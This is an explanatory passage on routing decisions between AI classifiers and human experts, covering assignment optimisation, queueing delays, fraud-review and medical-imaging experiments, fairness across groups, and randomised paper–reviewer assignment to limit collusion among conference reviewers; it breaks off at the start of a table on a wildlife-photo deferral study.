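| A | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Expert 1 is the best choice for every case, so a router that ignored capacity would send her all four. If the model handled all four alone, the expected number of correct answers would be 3.05. A natural shortcut is to make the assignment with the largest gain over the model first. This sends A to expert 1, for a gain of 0.25, and then D to expert 2, for a gain of 0.10, which brings the expected total to 3.40.

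The best assignment sends D to expert 1 and A to expert 2, for a total of 3.49. The shortcut misses this assignment because it ignores how well expert 2 could handle expert 1's cases. Expert 2's probability of being right is 0.05 lower than expert 1's on A and 0.14 lower on D, so giving expert 1 D instead of A raises the total by 0.09.

A router can reach the same assignment by applying a penalty for using each expert's time and sending each case wherever the gain minus the penalty is largest. Suppose the penalty is 0.15 of a correct answer for expert 1 and 0.05 for expert 2. After subtracting the penalty, case A gains 0.10 with expert 1 and 0.15 with expert 2, so it goes to expert 2. Case D gains 0.09 with expert 1 and 0.05 with expert 2, so it goes to expert 1. The model keeps B and C because neither expert's gain on them exceeds her penalty.

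A manager can use the same arithmetic to decide whose hours to extend. If expert 1 could take a second case, she would take B, and the total would rise to 3.61. Allowing expert 2 a second case would not raise the total. It would lower the total if K(j) were a quota she had to fill, because the best plan would then give her C, on which she is slightly worse than the model.

If these are the only conditions, this is a standard problem that software can solve exactly, even for large batches. Alves and colleagues used a more general solver, which can take a very long time to prove that it has found the best assignment, so they set a time limit. They saw no significant improvement beyond 60 seconds.

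### Cases that arrive one at a time

The router often has to assign a case before it knows what will arrive next. Suppose the four cases arrive in the order C, B, A, D, and each goes to the best option still free. Expert 1 then uses her only slot on C, for a gain of 0.02, and the total is 3.27. With prices of 0.15 and 0.05, the router gets 3.49 in any order, because the gain on C is less than expert 1's price.

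The operator has to estimate these prices from earlier days. If today's cases are harder than usual, the prices will be too low, and the experts will fill up early with cases that gain little. If today's cases are easier, the prices will be too high, and the experts will sit idle. The router can correct for this during the day by raising an expert's price when her slots are filling too fast and lowering it when they are filling too slowly. Alternatively, the operator can collect cases and assign them in batches, as Alves and colleagues do. This suits bank account applications, which can wait until the end of the day, but not card payments.

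Waiting for a review has its own drawbacks, and the wait grows much faster than the workload. If an expert reviews 10 cases an hour on average, and arrivals and review times are random, the standard queueing model gives an average time from arrival to decision of 1/(10 − a) hours, where a is the number of cases that arrive per hour. That is 30 minutes at 8 cases an hour, one hour at 9 and two hours at 9.5.

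The cost of passing a case should include the delay to the cases behind it. When the reviewer receives 8 cases an hour, an average of 4 are waiting or under review. At 9 cases an hour, the average is 9. The extra case each hour therefore adds five hours of total delay, only one of which is its own. If an hour's delay costs 2, passing that case costs 10 on top of the cost of the review. In the earlier example, an error cost 100, a review cost 8 and the reviewer was always right. Including the cost of delay raises the threshold for passing a case from an 8% chance of error to 18%.

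Urgency affects who should get a case. Suppose one expert would be right 95% of the time on a case but won't be free for two hours, while another would be right 90% of the time and is free now. If an error costs 100, waiting for the better expert saves 5 on average, so it is worthwhile only if each hour of delay costs less than 2.50.

Urgency also affects the order in which an expert should review her cases. To keep the total cost of delay low, she should start with the case that has the highest score, which is its hourly cost of delay divided by its review time in hours. A case with a delay cost of 6 an hour and a review time of 30 minutes scores 12, so it should come after one with a delay cost of 4 an hour and a review time of 10 minutes, which scores 24. The longer case then waits 10 minutes, at a cost of 1, whereas the reverse order would make the shorter case wait 30 minutes, at a cost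 of 2. The rule assumes that the cost rises steadily with time. If a review is worthless after a deadline and the best expert can't reach the case in time, the router should keep it or find a less accurate expert who can.

The best rule can reverse when the bottleneck shifts from the human reviewers to the AI systems. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models a workflow in which AI systems write drafts and a person must approve every one. Another AI model, called the judge, can screen drafts first and send back those it rejects. In a simplified example, suppose 70% of drafts are good, and the judge passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 drafts, it passes 56 good and 6 bad. About 90% of the drafts that reach reviewers are then good, so 100 reviews yield about 90 finished drafts instead of 70. But if the AI systems are the bottleneck, screening lowers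 the yield of 100 drafts from 70 to 56, because the judge sends back 14 good ones.

Lin and Zhang find the same reversal when tasks compete for the judge's time. When reviewers are scarce, the judge should first screen the tasks on which it is strict, meaning that it rarely passes bad work but often rejects good work. When the AI systems are scarce, it should first screen the tasks on which it is lenient, because these create less rework. Their model maximises the number of tasks finished over the long run, so a task's waiting time does not count in itself.

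### Fraud review with nine simulated analysts

Alves and colleagues built DeCCaF, a system that solves the assignment problem for each batch. They tested it on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications. The applications are modelled on real ones, and 1.1% are fraudulent. An alert model flags suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divides them between a classifier and nine simulated analysts.

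Its model of the analysts' accuracy takes the application and the analyst's identity as inputs, so it can learn what the analysts have in common as well as how they differ. Training it requires only one analyst's answer per application. The tests used about 2,900 past decisions from each analyst, on alerts that the simulation had assigned at random.

DeCCaF handles unequal error costs by weighting each training case in proportion to the cost of getting it wrong. In the central scenario, a missed fraud costs 1 and a wrong rejection costs 0.057, so one missed fraud is as bad as about 17.5 wrong rejections. If 10% of applications of some kind are fraudulent, the fraudulent ones carry 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.057) = 66% of the weight, and the classifier rejects all applications of that kind. It rejects any application whose real chance of fraud is above about 5.4%.

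The weighting gives the right choice for each individual application, but it doesn't quite minimise the cost of a batch. The published algorithm adds up the weighted chances of being right, so a 10-point improvement counts equally on every application. An application with a 50% chance of fraud has an average weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.057 = 0.53, and one with a 2% chance has 0.076. The same improvement therefore saves about seven times as much on the riskier application. Multiplying each weighted chance by the application's average weight would correct this.

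Alves and colleagues ran 25 tests in each of six scenarios. Each analyst took about a tenth of the alerts. The classifier could have handled far more, but they gave it about the same share because they wanted to see how well the system divides work among people. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts. The one-vs-all method has a separate model for each analyst and sends each alert to the analyst whose model gives the highest score, or to the next highest if that analyst has reached capacity.

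| Alert model's false-alarm rate | Cost of a wrong rejection | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

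Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF lowered the cost by 8.4% on average. It did significantly better than one-vs-all in five of six scenarios and no better than random assignment in the other. In the two scenarios where wrong rejections had the lowest cost, the estimates of when an analyst would be right were no better than chance. DeCCaF still did better than one-vs-all in one of these, possibly because it could choose well which alerts to leave to the classifier.

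The DeCCaF paper attributes the gains to modelling the team jointly. But DeCCaF also assigns the whole batch together, whereas one-vs-all fills up one analyst after another, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The simulated analysts are more realistic than most, because their errors depend on the details of the application and on the alert model's score. However, those errors still follow a smooth formula, which is easier to learn than a person's habits.

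Alves and colleagues train the classifier on all alerts, including those that people will probably decide. They argue that a classifier trained to leave the hard cases to experts would be dangerous when those experts are away. They also suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, to keep the analysts' records comparable and provide new training data.

### Setting workloads during training

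Nguyen and colleagues build the workload limits into the router. For each case, their router produces a probability for the model and for each expert. Training alternates between two steps, as in Dawid and Skene's method for estimating reliability. The first step fills in the experts' missing answers with probabilities, estimates who was the right choice for each training case, and adjusts those estimates to meet the workload limits. The second step trains the router and the classifier on the results.

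The adjustment scales down an overloaded expert's figures by the same factor on every case. Suppose the estimates favour expert 1 over expert 2 by 90% to 10% on one case and by 70% to 30% on another, so her average share is 80%. To bring it down to 50%, the procedure multiplies her figure on each case by about 0.22, then rescales the two experts' figures to total 100%. Her shares become 66% and 34%. She keeps most of the first case, where her advantage is larger, and gives up most of the second.

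Nguyen and colleagues deleted up to 70% of each expert's answers to test the method with incomplete data. The table shows accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Data | Experts | All answers available | 70% missing: best rival | 70% missing: Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2 simulated | 75.4% | 67.7% | 71.2% |
| Colon tissue | 2 pathologists | 89.5% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
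| Mouse bone | 8 annotators | 79.6% | 82.6% | 83.1% |

The advantage is clearest with the simulated experts. On the mouse bone images, every method did better with 70% of the answers missing than with none missing. Nguyen and colleagues explain that some annotators were more accurate on the training images than on the test images. With complete data, the router settled on the annotator with the best training record, who then did worse on the test images.

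Dividing the passed images evenly reduced accuracy only slightly, from 97.4% to 96.4% with three pathologists and from 90.1% to 89.7% with two. On the mouse bone images, even workloads improved accuracy because they kept the router from relying on one annotator. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an even division is usually preferable.

The loss in accuracy looks larger when measured in errors. With three pathologists, dividing the images more evenly raised the error rate from 2.6% to 3.7%, or about 40% more wrong diagnoses. But the test assumed that the best pathologist would stay 99% accurate while reading 75% more images. If the extra work lowered her accuracy by more than about 2.3 points, the uneven division would lose its advantage.

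Earlier methods of controlling workload during training were hard to tune. When Nguyen and colleagues tried to get 20% coverage by adding a penalty to the loss, a penalty weight of 1 gave 0% coverage and a weight of 50 gave 100%. Searching between those weights didn't work either. Their own method came closer to its targets. When two pathologists were each meant to receive 25% of the images, one received 24.9% and the other 20.4%.

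The router can assign each image as it arrives, without seeing the day's other images. But it limits each expert's average share of the images and doesn't enforce a daily maximum. On a day with 100 images, a pathologist with a 25% share would typically get about four more or fewer than 25. If she is ill, someone has to retrain the router to correct the shares, whereas with DeCCaF they only need to set her capacity to zero. The method also needs a separate model for each expert, which becomes burdensome with a large team. Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping similar experts or, as in DeCCaF, using one model that takes the expert's identity as an input.

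### Why more experts can weaken the classifier

Adding experts can make a system worse when the developer trains the classifier and the router together, because each expert adds a "defer" output that leaves a smaller share of the total for the answers. In theory, the best possible system can't get worse, because its router can ignore the added experts.

In the earlier example, where purchases were honest 70% of the time and one analyst was right 80% of the time, "approve" got 0.39 and "decline" got 0.17. With eight such analysts, the weights add up to 1 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4, so "approve" gets 0.095 and "decline" gets 0.041. The gap shrinks from 22 points to 5. With unlimited data, "approve" still ranks first, but with limited data, a small estimation error can put "decline" first. *When More Experts Hurt* identifies this smaller gap as the reason the classifier underfits, meaning it fails to learn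 the pattern in the data.

The paper's remedy is a loss called PiCCE, short for "pick the confident and correct expert". For each training case, it looks only at the experts who got the case right, picks the one to whom the router currently gives the highest score, and leaves out the others. The loss is

−log p(y) − log p(defer to that expert),

and the second term disappears if every expert was wrong. The total weight is now 1 plus the chance that at least one expert is right, so it never exceeds 2. With the eight analysts, and assuming they err independently, "approve" gets about 0.35 and "decline" 0.15, almost the same gap as with one.

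Picking the top-scoring expert among those who were right lets the loss change smoothly, because the top two have equal scores when they swap places. Picking the top-scoring expert whether or not she was right would also keep the total low, but the loss would jump whenever the top place passed from an expert who was right to one who was wrong, and training in small steps can't handle jumps.

The table shows the whole system's error rate, averaged over three runs. The simulated experts specialise in different dog breeds, so each one adds knowledge that the others lack.

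| Data | Experts | Standard loss | PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 4 simulated | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 20 simulated | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Mouse bone | 2 annotators | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Mouse bone | 8 annotators | 16.7% | 13.4% |

With eight annotators, PiCCE also left 61% of the images to the model, compared with 44% under the standard loss, so it made fewer errors while using less of the experts' time. The difference was even larger with one-vs-all training. With 20 simulated experts, the standard version was wrong on 66.6% of the ImageNet photographs and the PiCCE version on 42.3%.

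PiCCE is guaranteed to find the best rule if the most accurate expert on a case is also the one who, when added to any group of colleagues, most raises the chance that someone is right. This condition can fail if she tends to be right when her colleagues are, while a weaker expert is right when they are wrong. The paper doesn't show that the condition is necessary, so PiCCE may also work without it. PiCCE doesn't limit workloads, but a good classifier matters most when experts' time is short, because the model has to decide the cases they can't take. Training the classifier separately, as Alves and colleagues do, avoids the flattening altogether.

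### Routers that favour a few experts

A router can also learn to send too few cases to specialists. Suppose a generalist is the best choice for 70% of cases, and two specialists are best for 20% and 10%. A router that always chooses the generalist is then right 70% of the time, and one trained on few of the specialists' cases may do little better. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for systems whose model and experts are already fixed.

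The MILD method gives each expert her own margin, roughly proportional to the cube root of the number of training cases that favour her. If the generalist has 700 such cases and the specialist has 100, the specialist's margin is about half the generalist's. When the router scores the right expert too low on a training case, the loss divides the shortfall by her margin. Overlooking the specialist therefore counts about twice as much as overlooking the generalist.

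In a test with this 70-20-10 split on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the previous method sent 0.04% of cases to the rarer specialist. MILD sent 10.07%, and the error rate fell from 34.9% to 33.7%. All the experts were simulated or other AI models, so the result doesn't show how well the method would find human specialists.

When Cortes and colleagues used trained models as the experts on photographs of house numbers, MILD raised the most-used expert's share of cases from 52% to 77%, and the error rate fell from 7.5% to 5.8%. MILD does not aim for equal workloads, and this result suggests that an uneven division can be correct. If one person is best at most cases, a router that detects this will overload her unless it also has a capacity limit.

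### Group bias among experts

An expert may be less accurate for some groups of people than for others. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated defendants' risk of reoffending after seeing a model's prediction. The participants gave Black defendants higher risk estimates than the model had. Passing such cases to a person could make the decisions less fair.

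A router can use these differences to choose a fairer expert, but the assignment with the fewest errors can still leave one group worse off. Suppose a team has 50 cases from each of two groups, and Ana and Ben take 50 cases each. Ana is right on 97% of group 1 and 90% of group 2, while Ben is right on 85% of group 1 and 80% of group 2. Ana's lead over Ben is larger on group 1, so the most accurate assignment gives her all of group 1 and Ben all of group 2. The expected total is 88.5 correct decisions out of 100, but accuracy is 97% for group 1 and 80% for group 2.

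If Ana instead takes 39 cases from group 2 and 11 from group 1, accuracy is just under 88% for both groups. The expected total is 87.7 correct decisions out of 100, so closing the 17-point gap loses less than one correct decision. An operator can get this result by adding a limit on the gap to the assignment problem, or by minimising the higher of the two groups' error rates.

Keswani and colleagues train a classifier and a router together, and two variants of their system aim to lower error rates in every protected group. They tested the system on offensive-language data, first with simulated experts and then with real crowdworkers' answers. They report that it was more accurate than the classifier alone and than methods for allocating crowdsourced tasks, and that the fair variants reduced the disparity between groups of writers with different dialects.

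A router can also ask several experts about one case and combine their answers. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Asking three experts instead of one uses two more review slots and raises accuracy on that case by 9.6 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if those slots would add less than 4.8 points each on other cases.

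A fair router can become unfair when the team is busy. It may send one group's cases to the expert who judges them best. When she runs out of time, the remaining cases go to someone less accurate, and all the extra errors fall on that group. An operator should therefore compare error rates by group on the busiest days as well as over the whole year.

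## Recommending cases to experts and letting experts choose

The routers described so far start with a case and choose who decides it. Many systems also start with the expert. When she becomes free, the system ranks the waiting cases and offers her the best ones, or she picks from the queue herself. Conference peer review combines the two approaches, because reviewers state which papers they want before an algorithm assigns the papers.

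### Ranking cases for a free expert

A question-and-answer site such as Stack Overflow can't order anyone to answer, so a router there can only recommend questions to members who might. It can use five signals:

- topic match, or how closely the question resembles ones the member has answered before
- past success, such as the share of her answers that askers accepted
- availability, such as whether she is online and how many questions she already has open
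- the likelihood that she will take the question if the site offers it
- urgency, or how much it matters that the question has already waited.

Customer support uses similar signals. SimplrFlex, a support platform, lists nine criteria for routing a ticket. They include whether the expert is online, her current load, response time, customer reviews, accuracy rating and "take rate", which reflects how likely she is to accept the ticket rather than let it time out.

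Among these criteria, response time and take rate favour quick replies, the accuracy rating favours correct ones, and customer reviews favour replies that customers like, which may not be the correct ones. What the system optimises therefore depends on how the criteria are weighted, and SimplrFlex's list doesn't include the weights.

For example, suppose a support expert is free and three questions are waiting.

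| Question | Chance she accepts | Chance she is right | Chance the next-best expert is right | Time needed | Her interest (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password problem | 95% | 98% | 95% | 3 minutes | 1 |
| Billing dispute | 80% | 90% | 60% | 20 minutes | 2 |
| New feature | 90% | 95% | 90% | 10 minutes | 5 |

Ranking cases for quick replies puts the password problem first, while ranking them for the expert's satisfaction puts the new feature first. To get correct replies, the router should multiply the chance that she accepts a case by how much more likely she is to be right than the next-best expert. That gives 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 for the billing dispute, 0.045 for the new feature and 0.03 for the password problem. A router that used only her own chance of being right would send her the password problem, which almost anyone could solve.

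Urgency can change the order. If an error costs 100, the billing dispute scores 24 and the new feature 4.5. Suppose the customer asking about the new feature would otherwise wait three hours, at a cost of 10 an hour, while the other two customers can wait at no cost. Offering that question now saves another 30 if the expert accepts it, so its score rises to 0.90 × (5 + 30) = 31.5. Without an urgency term, a question that nobody likes scores low for every expert and can wait indefinitely.

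Simpler systems use rules instead of scores. ServiceNow's *Routing and assigning customer service cases* (2025) describes the matching rules in its widely used support software. Each rule pairs conditions on the case, such as product and priority, with conditions on the agent, such as skills, workload and availability. A "reverse matching" feature uses the same rules to find tasks for an agent. A separate assignment rule then gives the case to a person or group. Changing one rule doesn't update the other, so a manager who changes which cases a matching rule covers must also change the assignment rule, or the software will keep assigning cases under the old conditions.

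### When experts choose from the queue

Experts who can see the whole queue often ignore its order. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) studied 2.4 million radiological diagnoses. Doctors tended to group similar cases and to prioritize the ones they expected to finish fastest. They departed from the assigned order more as they gained experience.

These departures made them slower. Ibanez and colleagues estimated the effect of reordering by using chance variation in the cases that reached the doctors' queues. A simple comparison couldn't have isolated this effect, because doctors who reorder their cases may differ from the others in many ways. Picking the shortest cases first slowed doctors the most. Experienced doctors lost less time, though they reordered more often. Health Imaging, a trade publication, quotes the study's estimate that keeping to the assigned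 order would have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised annual profits by 3%.

The time doctors spend choosing cases could explain this result. Doing short cases first reduces the average wait if reading times are fixed and choosing takes no time. But if a radiologist spends 20 seconds picking each case and four minutes reading it, picking adds 8% to her work. The results on grouping fit this explanation, since doctors read faster when similar cases arrived already grouped and slower when they did the grouping themselves. A hospital could therefore have the software group the cases and let doctors override the order for medical reasons. Those overrides may be worthwhile even if they take time, since the study measured productivity and not the benefit to a patient whose urgent scan a doctor moved forward.

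Paying a flat fee per case can also encourage experts to pick easy cases. If a practice pays 20 per scan, a radiologist earns 240 an hour from five-minute scans and 80 an hour from 15-minute ones. If everyone takes the short scans, the long ones wait, however urgent they are. A practice can reduce the incentive by paying in proportion to expected reading time. It can also show each radiologist only the next few cases, or assign any case that several people have skipped.

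### Experts with no record

A router that favors experts with a good record sends them more cases, which lengthens their record. In SimplrFlex, for example, having resolved more tickets makes an expert more likely to receive new ones.

For example, suppose the router picks between two equally good experts with probabilities proportional to the number of tickets each has resolved. If one has resolved 99 and a newcomer has resolved 1, the newcomer can expect about 10 of the next 1,000 tickets. Her expected share stays at 1% however long the process runs.

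Even two newcomers can end up with very different shares of the tickets. If each starts with one resolved ticket, this is a standard probability problem called Pólya's urn. Every long-run split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one of them ends up with more than three quarters of the tickets. A manager who looked only at the totals could easily mistake this luck for skill.

One remedy is the exploration described earlier. Suppose a company has 20 experts and 1,000 tickets a day, and assigns 5% of the tickets at random among them. Each expert gets an average of 2.5 random tickets a day, or 50 in 20 working days. If a newcomer gets 90% of those right, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is small enough to identify a very weak expert but not to rank the good ones.

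Another option is to guarantee every expert a minimum share of tickets. SimplrFlex says it was designed to give every expert some tickets, because nobody can improve their reviews without any, and that better performers get more. This gives newcomers work, but if the router fills their share with easy tickets, their records still won't be comparable with other experts' records.

A cap on each expert's load helps newcomers only if it is tight. In the same company, a cap of 60 tickets a day would let the other 19 experts take up to 19 × 60 = 1,140 tickets, so the newcomer could still get none. A cap of 50 would leave 50 tickets for her.

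### How conferences match papers to reviewers

Large computer science conferences have too many papers to assign by hand. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) reports that submissions to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, grew from about 2,400 a decade ago to more than 21,000 in its latest cycle. Reviewers skim titles and abstracts, then bid on papers, for example by marking them "eager" or "not willing". An algorithm assigns papers to reviewers based on these bids and other signals.

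The other signals are usually text similarity, which compares the paper with the reviewer's own publications, and the overlap between the subject areas that authors and reviewers select. Conferences have combined these signals in different ways. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) describes a score that multiplies the sum of text and subject similarity by a bid factor between 0.25 and 1, so for the same similarity, the strongest bid gives four times the score of the weakest.

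AAAI, another large AI conference, uses the bid as an exponent. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, give the formula as

score = (content score)^(bid value),

where the content score lies between 0 and 1. It came from text similarity alone in the first phase of reviewing, and from 70% text similarity and 30% subject area in the second. The table shows how much a bid can change the score.

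| Bid | Bid value | Score if content score is 0.5 | Score if content score is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not willing | 20 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Not entered | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| In a pinch | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Willing | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Eager | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

An eager reviewer with a content score of 0.5 thus outranks a reviewer with a score of 0.8 who didn't bid. The eager reviewer would need only 0.41 to tie.

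The algorithm then solves the assignment problem from the previous section, but maximises total score instead of minimising total cost. The conditions differ slightly in that every paper gets a fixed number of reviewers instead of a single decision-maker, and no one reviews a paper on which she has a conflict of interest. This is a linear program because the total and the conditions are sums over the chosen pairings. Even if the software is allowed to assign fractions of a paper, at least one best solution always uses only whole assignments, so the software can solve the problem exactly at this scale.

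The total score measures how well the signals match, and organisers have mostly set the weights by looking at a few sample assignments. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) estimated how other weights would have affected reviewers' self-reported expertise. The organisers of a 2021 workshop with 95 papers had given text and bids equal weight. Raising the weight on text to between 75% and 90% would have significantly increased self-reported expertise.

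At AAAI 2022, which had 8,450 papers, giving text too little weight relative to subject areas made assignments worse, and there was some sign that giving positive bids more weight would have helped slightly. Bids therefore seem informative, which is a reason to keep them. But these results depend on reviewers' own ratings, and a reviewer who bid dishonestly to get a paper could also overstate her expertise on it.

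### How bids help people collude

Reviewers give up nothing by bidding on a paper, and organisers can't check whether their interest is genuine. A reviewer can therefore bid on a friend's paper to praise it, or on a rival's to reject it.

Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, simulated dishonest bidding with data from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. The dishonest reviewer bid positively on one target paper and negatively on all the others. Without a bid, only the four reviewers with the highest text similarity to a paper had much chance of getting it. The reviewer ranked eighth by similarity never got the paper without bidding and always got it with manipulated bids. With manipulated bids, even the reviewer ranked 100th got it more than a quarter of the time.

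Xing and Brian describe people who post openly on WhatsApp, Telegram and X to find strangers who will trade good reviews. Each partner agrees to bid on the other's paper and give it a high score. In theory, both should break the deal if it happens only once, because after they are assigned each other's papers, writing an inflated review takes effort and risks punishment but doesn't affect the score their own paper gets. Xing and Brian argue that the deals can survive because authors see the reviews of their own papers, deadlines come round every few months, and the group remembers who kept their word.

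In a simulated conference, a deal between two people raised the chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Collusion displaced 70 honest papers, and the harm fell almost entirely on the authors who lost their places. The average quality of accepted papers changed by only 0.002, so the collusion would not show up in the conference's published statistics.

*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a conference of 100 synthetic papers with language models as the reviewers. It compared honest reviewers with a group in which some colluded, keeping the papers, expertise and assignment method the same. By bidding collusively, colluders more than doubled how often they were assigned their target papers. They also scored those papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did. The effects on the conference as a whole were modest.

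The size of the first effect depends heavily on the assignment rule. In this simulation, the score was text similarity plus twice the bid. Raising a bid by one level, from "high" to "very high", added 2 points, while text similarity could hardly exceed 1. Bids therefore mattered even more than they do at AAAI.

Both papers found that software had trouble detecting collusion from the bids. Zhou and colleagues had their colluders bid only on papers close to their expertise, where honest reviewers also bid. In Xing and Brian's tests, colluders hid their bids among genuine ones, spread them around a ring of people and manipulated text similarity. No detector then scored above 0.322 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of colluders found with the share of accusations that are right.

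### Randomised assignment

Since detection is so hard, Jecmen and colleagues limit what a dishonest bid can achieve. They assign a probability to each reviewer-paper pair instead of a yes or no. They choose the probabilities that maximise the expected total score under the usual conditions, plus a cap on each probability. With a cap of 50%, no reviewer has more than an even chance of getting any particular paper, whatever she bids.

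Suppose two papers need one reviewer each, and two reviewers can each take one paper. Reviewer 1 scores 0.9 on paper A and 0.6 on paper B. Reviewer 2 scores 0.5 on paper A and 0.7 on paper B. The best assignment gives A to reviewer 1 and B to reviewer 2, for a total of 1.6. If no pairing can have a probability above 50%, every pairing must have a probability of exactly 50%, and the expected total is 1.35, or 84% of the best.

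The program must then draw an actual assignment. It draws the pairings together, because separate draws could give both reviewers paper A. It first finds a loop of undecided pairings, such as 1 with A, A with 2, 2 with B, and B with 1. It raises alternate probabilities around the loop and lowers the rest by the same amount, until one of them reaches 0 or 1. It chooses at random which set to raise, with odds that keep each pairing's overall probability at the planned value. It repeats the process until every pairing is decided. In the example, one coin toss settles all four pairings.

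The cap lowers the total score less at a large conference because most papers have several reviewers who are almost equally suitable. On the ICLR data, a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible total score. In the bidding simulation, it limited the dishonest reviewer's chance of success to 50%. Jecmen and colleagues could also prevent members of the same group, such as a university, from reviewing the same paper, with little or no further loss. Very low caps may be impossible to meet. If each paper needs three reviewers, a 10% cap requires at least 30 eligible reviewers, and one of their smaller datasets had only 24.

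The drop in score may also overstate the loss in expertise. At the 2021 workshop, randomisation lowered the total score considerably, but Saveski and colleagues estimated that it barely changed the expertise reviewers reported. They also found little loss overall at AAAI 2022, which used a cap of 52%.

The cap applies to each pairing, so a colluder can get around it by finding more partners. If she has four, each with an independent 50% chance of getting her paper, there is a 94% chance that at least one will get it. The cap also doesn't stop a reviewer who gets a friend's paper by luck from inflating its score.

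But Xing and Brian point out that randomisation also makes it harder for colluders to check on each other. Suppose a colluder is 80% sure that her partner bid on her paper, and he could not have got the paper without bidding. If bids succeed 95% of the time and he doesn't get the paper, she should be only 17% sure that he bid. If bids succeed 50% of the time, she should still be 67% sure. She can no longer tell whether he cheated her or was unlucky, so the threat of exclusion from the group is much weaker.

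### What large conferences did in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS first randomised its assignment of papers to reviewers in 2024. According to Xu, Fang and colleagues, the organisers kept the assignment's total score close to the maximum and added constraints against poor matches. In 2025, NeurIPS still called bids an important input and warned reviewers that it would request an ethics investigation if it suspected deceptive bidding.

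Other conferences also kept bidding. ICML (2026), a machine learning conference, told its mandatory reviewers that they had to bid. According to its *LLM Policy*, it also matched reviewers partly by which of two policies on language models they preferred. Choice still depends on having enough reviewers. ACL Rolling Review, which requires authors to review in return for submitting, told them in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) that it couldn't reduce anyone's load because no volunteers could take over the work. Instead, it let them withdraw their papers without the usual penalty.

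AAAI 2026, which had 22,495 papers and 24,854 reviewers in the first phase, made the most detailed changes. Besides a cap, its assignment program gives diminishing credit for adding probability to the same pairing, which spreads assignments among similar reviewers. Suppose the credit for probability x is x − x²/2, and two reviewers compete for one place. If they score 0.80 and 0.78, the best assignment probabilities are about 51% and 49%. If they score 0.80 and 0.40, the best probabilities are about 67% and 33%.

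The program also rewards assigning each paper reviewers from different regions, and penalises assigning past co-authors to the same paper. It also penalises 2-cycles, in which two people bid on and review each other's papers. The table compares the result with the standard linear program that AAAI used in 2025.

| Measure | Phase 1: standard | Phase 1: new | Phase 2: standard | Phase 2: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
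| Total score, as a share of the maximum | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Pairs of past co-authors on one paper | 1,028 | 158 | 637 | 240 |
| 2-cycles with mutual bids | 950 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| Regional diversity index | 0.555 | 0.747 | 0.627 | 0.662 |

Removing 2-cycles barely lowered the total score. When Cui and colleagues turned off only the penalty for 2-cycles on one of their datasets, 197 of them appeared and the score rose by just 0.1%. Honest reviewers also kept most of their choice. Of the 16,010 reviewers who had made at least one positive bid, more than half received only papers they had bid on. Some of the 950 cycles avoided in the first phase may not have involved collusion, since two specialists in a narrow field may well want to read each other's work.

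In August 2026, AAAI (2026) told its community it had evidence of people coordinating bids outside the conference system. For AAAI-27, it banned 2-cycles, in which two people review each other's papers, from the main assignment runs when they result from mutual bids. It had previously only penalised them. Other 2-cycles are heavily penalised rather than banned, because they can arise naturally where few people know a subject. Organisers will audit the reviews in any 2-cycles that remain, including those created by adding emergency reviewers. Sanctions range from rejecting papers without review to bans of several years.

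These rules cover only pairs. Three authors can still arrange for the first to review the second's paper, the second the third's, and the third the first's. Banning longer cycles would also rule out a larger number of honest assignments, and a slightly larger ring could still avoid the ban.

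## How experts perform on the cases passed to them

Developers estimate an expert's accuracy from her past decisions, which she usually made on an ordinary mix of cases and without help from a model. A router sends her mostly hard cases, may show her the model's answer, and may change how much time she has for each case. Any of these changes can make her more or less accurate than estimated.

### Telling people that the model deferred

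Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested how much the message that comes with a case matters. The task was to say whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Their router passed on the photographs, about 1% of the total, for which an AI model's score fell in a middle band. The model was right on 57.7% of these and 97.8% of the rest.

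The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each 80 photographs that the model had deferred on, 20 under each of four conditions. They chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. They explained the model and its deferrals to participants beforehand, but did not tell them that the model had deferred on every photograph in the test.

| What the participant saw with the photograph | Accuracy |
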